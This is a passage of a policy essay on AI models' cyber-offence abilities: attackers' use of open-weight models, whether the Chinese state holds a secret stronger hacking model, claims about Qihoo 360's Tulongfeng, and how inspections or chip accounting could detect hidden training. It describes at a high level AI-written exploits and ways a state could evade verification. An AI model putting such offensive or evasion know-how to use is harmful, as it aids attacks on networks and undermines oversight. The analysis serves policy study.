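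Later that month, the news made Lambert's position harder to defend. *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) describes a week of severe software flaws that affected thousands of major sites, including flaws in GitLab, where many companies keep their code, and a pair known as PHP2Shell. People began to call it Black October. On 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but said he was nervous about it. He conceded that "fine" understated the cost of the changes the software industry would have to make.

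Black October does not settle the dispute, because defenders as well as attackers can cause a surge in newly disclosed flaws. Fasano and colleagues say that defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Such work would produce many disclosures even if no criminal had downloaded GLM-5.3. Reports of actual hacks also rose, but that increase doesn't show which models the attackers used, if any.

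Lambert also argues that finding a flaw is only one step towards causing harm. His example is an attack on Firefox that researchers at Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3 (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). A criminal using it would still have to get people to visit a malicious page. That is a real obstacle, but criminals have long tricked people into opening links.

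### What attackers choose, and what stops them

Field reports can show which models attackers use, and these are not always the ones with the highest scores. TeamT5 had recorded no attacks with Kimi K3 by late August, and its researchers thought the model was too expensive for hackers to run. They saw hackers choosing DeepSeek, which was weaker but cheaper and refused less. A government that watched only the highest-scoring models would have missed the one these hackers preferred. This pattern may change, since Kimi K3's weights had been public for only about a month, and some attacks may have gone unreported.

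Real attackers can also choose their targets, whereas a cyber range gives a model one network to attack. DeepSeek's failures on n8n barely hindered knaithe, because thousands of other installations were left to try. Unit 42 notes that ordinary settings stopped the attacks, and that weaker settings would have left systems open to them. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that the AI-run campaigns seen so far relied on familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and unpatched software.

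The logs also show mistakes that would not lower a model's score on AISI's ranges, which have no penalty for being noticed. For example, DeepSeek's agent exposed its own operator. The NCSC said in March 2026 that attacks by models at the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. Newer models may be quieter, and investigators probably catch mainly the careless attackers.

Field reports can't show how capable the models are at their best, since an attack may also fail because of the user, the target or an old version of the model. Hackers' choices among public models also don't show what the Chinese state keeps for itself.

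Field reports also lack the controlled comparisons possible in a laboratory, where AISI can run two models on the same network ten times each. TeamT5 reported that Grimfengxi wrote exploits with DeepSeek, but nobody can repeat the operation without DeepSeek to see whether the group would have succeeded anyway.

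## Does the Chinese state run stronger models than those published?

No public evidence shows that the Chinese state has an AI model better at hacking than the ones anyone can download. The idea that it might is speculation, and the best-known version is a forecast from the newsletter ChinaTalk. *China's Mythos Moment*, published in July 2026, describes three ways Beijing might react once a Chinese laboratory matched Anthropic's Mythos. In the "black-box" scenario, the government and the laboratory would keep the model for themselves and release a weakened version, so outsiders would "only ever hear rumors" of the original.

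Three of the four writers thought this was the least likely outcome and gave it a 10 to 20 per cent chance. The fourth, Irene Zhang, gave it 45 per cent and added that outsiders would not find out.

A later Moonshot release has partly tested the forecast. The company published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and in December the model matched Mythos 5 at attacking AISI's simulated networks. Beijing did not keep that model from the public, though it could still have a stronger one.

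### Four versions of the claim

The claim that the Chinese state has something stronger than the published models could mean any of four things, and several could be true of the same agency at once.

| Version | What it requires | What outsiders might see |
|---|---|---|
| State units improve published models with their own training and tools | Skilled staff and practice tasks | Military requests for DeepSeek or Qwen |
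| A developer gives the state a build without data removal | A stronger build, and a developer willing or forced to share it | A leaked contract, or attacks slightly beyond the published model's ability |
| A state body or contractor has trained a separate model | Thousands of advanced chips and scarce researchers | Unexplained chip use, or researchers who stop publishing |
| State units use foreign closed-weight models | Disguised, resold or stolen access | Suspicious accounts in the provider's records |

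### Improved copies of published models

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, openly asks companies for systems that use published models. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a March 2025 notice in which a PLA unit in Anhui Province asked for a cyber range that would work with "DeepSeek and other large models" and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* also draws on a PLA procurement platform. TeamT5 has also reported state-linked hackers using DeepSeek.

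A procurement notice shows what a unit wanted to buy, not what it received or how well it worked. Further training might improve a model's hacking ability only a little, as when OpenAI trained gpt-oss on a few hundred puzzles, or a great deal, as Z.ai says it did for GLM-5.3. A state agency would have some advantages over both companies, because it employs experienced hackers and doesn't need its model to be good at anything besides hacking.

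The Chinese state may also have better practice material. The Record's *Leaked technical documents show China rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbors' critical infrastructure* describes a secret platform called Expedition Cloud, where attackers practise on replicas of networks. *Critical strike*, by netaskari, found that the platform's design included libraries of targets, tools and known vulnerabilities, as well as exercises between attacking and defending teams.

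Recordings of these exercises would be very useful for training a model, because examples of skilled people carrying out a whole network attack are hard to find. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, says the platform could train AI to support attacks. But the platform was designed around 2021, before language models could do such work, so its builders probably intended it for human trainees.

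### A build without data removal

Moonshot published a score for a build of Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the filtering, which implies that a stronger build existed than the one it released. It is unknown whether any state agency has a copy.

Chinese regulators have opportunities to ask for a stronger, unpublished model. Public-facing AI services must pass a government security review and register before launch, Martin reports. In *Kimi and Xi*, a July podcast from ChinaTalk, Irene Zhang thought officials in close contact with the laboratories would probably know what a new model can do. Her colleague Aqib Zakaria thought the formal checks did not cover hacking. In that case, the developer would have to tell officials that its model was exceptional, and they would have to believe it.

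The state is also becoming an investor. DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) from investors that included state funds, although its founder put in 20 billion yuan of his own money to keep control. State investment could make it harder for a company to refuse a government request, but it isn't evidence that the government has made one.

The transfer would matter less than it sounds for Kimi K3.1 Pro, because an agency could make up much of the difference by running the published model more often. In ChinaTalk's scenario, the government makes sure that the public version is too weak to help its enemies. Moonshot's reduction looks different, because a government with that aim would be very unlikely to have approved a public model that can take over a company network.

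A stronger unreleased model would not show that the state was involved, either. Laboratories inside and outside China hold back models because they are still testing them, want to sell access or fear misuse. Anthropic, for example, first gave Mythos Preview only to selected companies and open-source developers, through Project Glasswing. *China claims to have developed AI ‘cyber nuclear weapon’* (Titcomb, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency tried the model on classified government systems.

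An American agency had a stronger model than the public did, so it would not be surprising if a Chinese agency did too. To establish that the Chinese state was directing a developer, investigators would need evidence such as an order to withhold a model, a contract to supply it to the state, or records of officials deciding what to leave out of the public version.

### A separate state model

China has kept large strategic projects secret before. Irene Zhang cites its nuclear weapons and satellite programme, and the factories and cities that Mao's government built in remote regions during the Cold War. She argues that a model would be easier to hide than a mine or a factory. Satellite images can show a data centre but not which chips are inside or how heavily they are used, and outsiders have no reliable estimate of China's total computing power.

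Researchers would be harder to hide, because China has a limited number of leading AI researchers, and many of them know one another and have worked abroad. Colleagues would notice if several disappeared into a government project. Zhang therefore thinks the state would take over part of an existing company instead of starting a new laboratory.

The military's record with AI also makes a separate model less likely. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) notes that China's state defence companies have struggled to develop advanced AI and that the PLA increasingly buys from commercial firms. McFaul and Bresnick write that, to their knowledge, commercial laboratories rather than the government are developing China's most capable models.

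A separate model would probably have to be large. According to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, Anthropic said some of Mythos Preview's hacking abilities came from general improvements rather than deliberate training. A small model trained only on attacks might therefore lack the programming and planning skills that an attack needs.

A rule of thumb gives the computing power required to train a model:

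C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the number of calculations, N is the number of weights the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in its training. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion weights per token. If a similar model trained on 30 trillion tokens, which is an assumption, it would need about 1.9 × 10²⁵ calculations. At a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second for each Nvidia H100 chip, the work would occupy about 6,000 chips for three months.

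The known military requests are much smaller. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to research radar-like and infrared signatures using DeepSeek and Qwen models. Training the model above on sixteen chips would take more than 90 years. But sixteen H100s have several times the memory needed to run GLM-5.3, so a purchase of this size suits a unit that wants to use or adapt a published model.

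McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware from 2023 to 2026, but could not tell how much of it the PLA uses. The state could also borrow a company's chips for three months without buying any, though this would take them away from commercial work when Chinese companies are already short of computing power. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), the security executive Pukar Hamal argued that China lacks the most advanced chips and the data needed for a competitive leading model. Chinese developers have since come fairly close anyway with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

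Smaller state-linked models do exist. A team at Xidian University released one called XuanZhi in June 2026 for cryptography research, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026). In October 2025, China's internet regulator told government agencies not to put state secrets into models that are not "secrets-informed", in Irene Zhang's translation. Zhang infers that some models are allowed to handle secrets. This seems fair, but such a model could be an ordinary copy of DeepSeek on a classified network.

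### Tulongfeng

The boldest public claim to have matched Mythos came from Qihoo 360, a security company on an American blacklist. In June 2026, its founder, Zhou Hongyi, presented Tulongfeng, a system that searches software for flaws. Titcomb reports that Zhou called it a "Chinese version of Mythos". Zhou said it was weaker than Mythos by itself but made an equally good hacking tool when combined with the firm's other technology.

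The US government has kept Qihoo 360 on a blacklist since 2020 over alleged links to the Chinese military. In June 2026, the Pentagon also accused it of ties to Chinese intelligence. These alleged links make it more plausible that the state could use Tulongfeng, but they aren't evidence of how good the system is.

Qihoo 360 mainly presented a count of vulnerabilities. It said Tulongfeng had found 3,432, of which Chinese authorities had confirmed 105, about 3 per cent. Some of the others may have been awaiting review, and some may have been duplicates or mistakes. Quartz (2026) notes that Reuters could not verify the figures, and no outside tester has published results for the system.

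Even if all 3,432 flaws were real, the number would not show that Tulongfeng matched Mythos. A weaker system can find more flaws if it searches more software, or software that nobody has checked before. A fair test would give both systems the same programs and budget, and measure whether they could turn the flaws into working exploits.

Zhou's explanation counts against a secret stronger model. He conceded that Chinese models were 20 to 30 per cent behind American ones in basic ability. The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos* reports him saying that China could not wait for better models. Red Hot Cyber's *China responds to the Anthropic Mythos* (2026) describes his alternative as a team of specialised agents in place of one exceptional model. Qihoo 360 supports these agents with its own vulnerability data and automated tools. On this account, Tulongfeng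 is an ordinary model with an unusually good scaffold, much like the first of the four versions.

An outside researcher had already examined Qihoo 360's earlier claims. In the weeks around Mythos Preview's announcement in April, the company said that another AI system had helped it find nearly 1,000 vulnerabilities, more than 50 of them serious. It claimed that its agent had taken minutes to find a critical flaw in Microsoft Office that had gone unnoticed for about eight years. It also claimed to have found a flaw in Windows that Microsoft credits to researchers from Taiwan and South Korea.

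SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* reports that Eugenio Benincasa, a researcher at ETH Zurich, judged the system significant but not yet equal to Mythos. He compared it to Google's Big Sleep, which speeds up separate stages of the search for flaws but does not run the whole process alone.

Zhou had reasons to make the strongest claim he could, because he sells security products and was urging China to build a rival to Mythos. ChinaTalk host Jordan Schneider called the company's campaign the funniest thing to happen in the Chinese AI race in weeks.

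### What the state learns from flaw reports

Benincasa thinks a Chinese law may matter more than how Qihoo 360's system compares with Mythos. The law, in force since September 2021, gives companies two days to report a newly discovered flaw in their products to China's industry ministry. SecurityWeek says the law also requires researchers to report flaws to the government before publishing them, and that it channels their work to state intelligence. The state can therefore learn of a flaw while people are still running the faulty software.

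These reports could help train a hacking model. A good report identifies the faulty version of a program, explains the flaw and often includes an input that triggers it. An engineer could turn each report into a practice task for reinforcement learning, with a program to check whether the model's exploit worked. Unpublished reports would also make an excellent private test.

The state's advantage over companies may be modest, because many flaws become public after they are repaired and anyone can turn those into practice tasks, as Lee and Brumley did with 41 flaws in V8. The government's collection of reports would add newer flaws and more flaws in Chinese products. No public evidence shows that an agency has trained a model on the reports.

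The reports also give the state less reason to build such a model, because an agency that knows about an unpatched flaw can have its own hackers exploit it. ChinaTalk's Lily Ottinger says that the Chinese government already lives in "a world of cyber exploit abundance" because it has systematically collected unknown flaws for years. A model could still help the state attack more targets, or find flaws in foreign software that Chinese researchers rarely study.

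### Borrowing American models

A Chinese agency that wants a stronger model than those Chinese developers publish could try to use an American one. GTG-1002, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state, used Claude in 2025.

TokenFeed's *China May Have Read Anthropic's Homework* repeats an unconfirmed Semafor story that the White House suspected a China-linked group of having gained access to Mythos. This suspicion reportedly contributed to the American export restrictions in June. If the suspicion was correct, the group briefly had a better hacking model than any Chinese company had published.

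This kind of access is much less useful than having the weights. When Anthropic took its strongest models offline in June, an intruder using its service would have lost access to them too. Martin reports that in December, Anthropic said it would stop all customers from using Claude for work on breaking encryption. An agency planning a long operation would have reason to prefer a weaker model on its own server.

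Chinese agencies may also benefit from American models without using them directly. In September, Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group that had used Claude to look for flaws and had found several previously unknown ones in a major security product. Two of the group's members were undergraduates at a university in Hunan. Under China's reporting law, discoveries like the group's could reach the state.

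### Alarm in Beijing

Chinese officials have reacted to Mythos as if they lacked anything comparable. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reported in August that officials privately feared the United States could turn the model into an offensive weapon. Zhou complained publicly that China had no part in Project Glasswing, through which more than 40 organisations could use Mythos Preview. In *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026), he says that Americans could search Chinese systems for flaws while China could not even "catch a glimpse of Mythos".

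In September, Chen Yixin, the head of the Ministry of State Security, also warned of AI's dangers in an official article, which *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) describes as rare. Chen listed six dangers and named Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model, as threats to Chinese infrastructure. He described a "disruptive upgrade" in the ability to find flaws and build attacks. He did not claim that anyone had used either model against China, and he did not mention China's own hacking.

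Chen's ministry runs China's foreign intelligence, so he would probably know if it had a model like Mythos. But he would not announce it in a journal. He would also have reason to worry about Mythos whether or not the ministry had such a model, because a model that attacks foreign networks does not protect Chinese ones.

The weight of such evidence depends on how much more likely it is under one explanation than the other. In terms of odds,

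new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if there is a secret model ÷ chance of the evidence if there isn't).

Suppose somebody thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that China has a secret model as good as Mythos. They might see a 90 per cent chance of an article like Chen's appearing if China had no such model and a 60 per cent chance if it did. Reading the article should then lower their estimate to about 10 per cent. These numbers are invented, but any plausible ones would give a small change. Private fears are somewhat better evidence than public ones, since officials have less reason to pretend to one another.

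The alarm also concerns an earlier period. In August, Chinese officials could not download a model as good as Mythos, but by November they could download Kimi K3.1 Pro. A secret model would now have to be better than Kimi K3.1 Pro to be worth the effort.

The government may yet keep the next such model to itself. Reuters reported in July that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. Analysts quoted in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) thought tighter rules might be imminent. If regulators start blocking releases, outsiders will lose their best evidence of what Chinese laboratories can build.

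### Why the claim resists checking

Testers cannot get a secret model's weights or send it prompts, and they usually cannot know whether it exists. An attack that seems beyond any published model might be the work of skilled people using a software flaw that is not publicly known, rather than a secret model.

The governments that know most are unlikely to share what they know. China would conceal a model it used for spying. An American agency that discovered one might keep quiet to protect its source, so the lack of public reports doesn't mean that American intelligence has found nothing.

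Many of those who do speak gain from making the threat look larger. Qihoo 360 can attract customers and state support by claiming to match Mythos. American companies can use Chinese progress to argue for looser restrictions on themselves or tighter ones on China, and officials can use it to ask for money. A state might also want rivals to believe it has a weapon it doesn't have, since a deterrent works only if the other side believes in it. Zhou spoke of a "reciprocal strategic deterrence capability".

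Because these motives conflict, people can explain away almost any evidence. Someone convinced that a secret model exists can treat official alarm as a pretence and the lack of leaks as good security. To make the claim testable, they would have to name something they expect to observe by a certain date that would be unlikely if no such model existed.

### What could shift the odds

The available methods would work best against a large separate model and worst against an improved copy of a published one.

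| Method | Improved published model | Build without data removal | Large separate model | Foreign closed-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting for chips and electricity | Very unlikely to detect it | Very unlikely | Possible | No use |
| Procurement notices | Good for ordinary units | Unlikely | Possible, through large purchases | Unlikely |
| Leaks | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
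| Forensic traces | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Good, if the provider recognises the user |
| Inspection or hardware checks | Very unlikely | Only with access to the developer's builds | Good, on chips that the agreement covers | No use |

Chip accounting adds up the advanced chips China has made, imported and smuggled, then subtracts those in known use. Estimates of that total are so uncertain that they could miss the 6,000 chips in the earlier example. Electricity records offer a rough check. With servers and cooling, those chips would draw about 8 megawatts, which is easy to notice at an isolated military site but hard to detect inside a commercial data centre that uses hundreds of megawatts.

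Further training takes far less computing power than the original training. With one per cent as many tokens, 600 chips could finish in nine days, and a company could fit the job between two ordinary jobs. It might look like any other work in the records.

Procurement notices can reveal a surprising amount. Probasco and colleagues studied more than 9,000 AI-related PLA requests from 2023 and 2024. One was for AI to test the strength of encryption methods, apparently including one that Japan's government used until 2013, which suggests an interest in reading old intercepted messages. Most of the projects were small, often with deadlines three to six months away. But the collection contains no classified requests and doesn't show which projects succeeded. Recorded Future (2025) also searched military journals, research papers and patents, which might show when researchers working on a sensitive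 subject stop publishing.

Leaks, often from contractors, have revealed things that the state certainly wanted to hide. Krebs on Security's *New Leak Shows Business Side of China's APT Menace* (2024) describes more than 500 documents, apparently from the Shanghai company i-SOON, that showed government agencies hiring private firms to spy abroad. DomainTools' *The Knownsec Leak* found that another security company's clients included police bureaus and defence research institutes. A contract for a special build of a model could leak in the same way. A leak that included the model's weights would be the most useful, because anyone could then run the tests that AISI runs on published models.

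Investigators can take years to expose even conventional hacking tools. In August 2026, US authorities seized internet domains belonging to a contractor group that the FBI calls QTFY. Lee reports that the group worked for a Nanjing company whose clients included the Ministry of State Security and the PLA. The group had operated since 2018, using a scanner that ran on many machines connected to central domains. Investigators could seize those domains, but an agency can run a model on its own server without any. The group was still scanning targets in June 2026, including a US election system that it failed to break into. This is slight evidence that at least some state contractors were not using anything extraordinary.

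The strongest checks would require China's consent. Under an agreement, inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and compare their use with a list of declared training runs. Chips could also keep tamper-resistant records of how much computation they had done, along with occasional hashes of the weights in their memory. Inspectors could then look for large undeclared jobs, and perhaps use proposed methods for proving what data a model was trained on. No such agreement exists, and China would have to trust that the inspectors were not also spying on its companies.

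Finding nothing is reassuring only if the search would probably have found a stronger model had one existed. If the starting estimate that the state has carried out a large secret training run is 15 per cent, and a search would catch such a run 80 per cent of the time, finding nothing should lower the estimate to about 3 per cent. If the starting estimate is the same for an improved copy of a published model, but a search would catch one only 5 per cent of the time, finding nothing should lower the estimate only to about 14 per cent.

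Any realistic agreement would also set a minimum size for the jobs countries must declare, since inspectors could not examine every small one. An agency could keep its extra training below that limit or use chips outside the agreement. Somebody could then carry the finished model into a military base on a portable drive.
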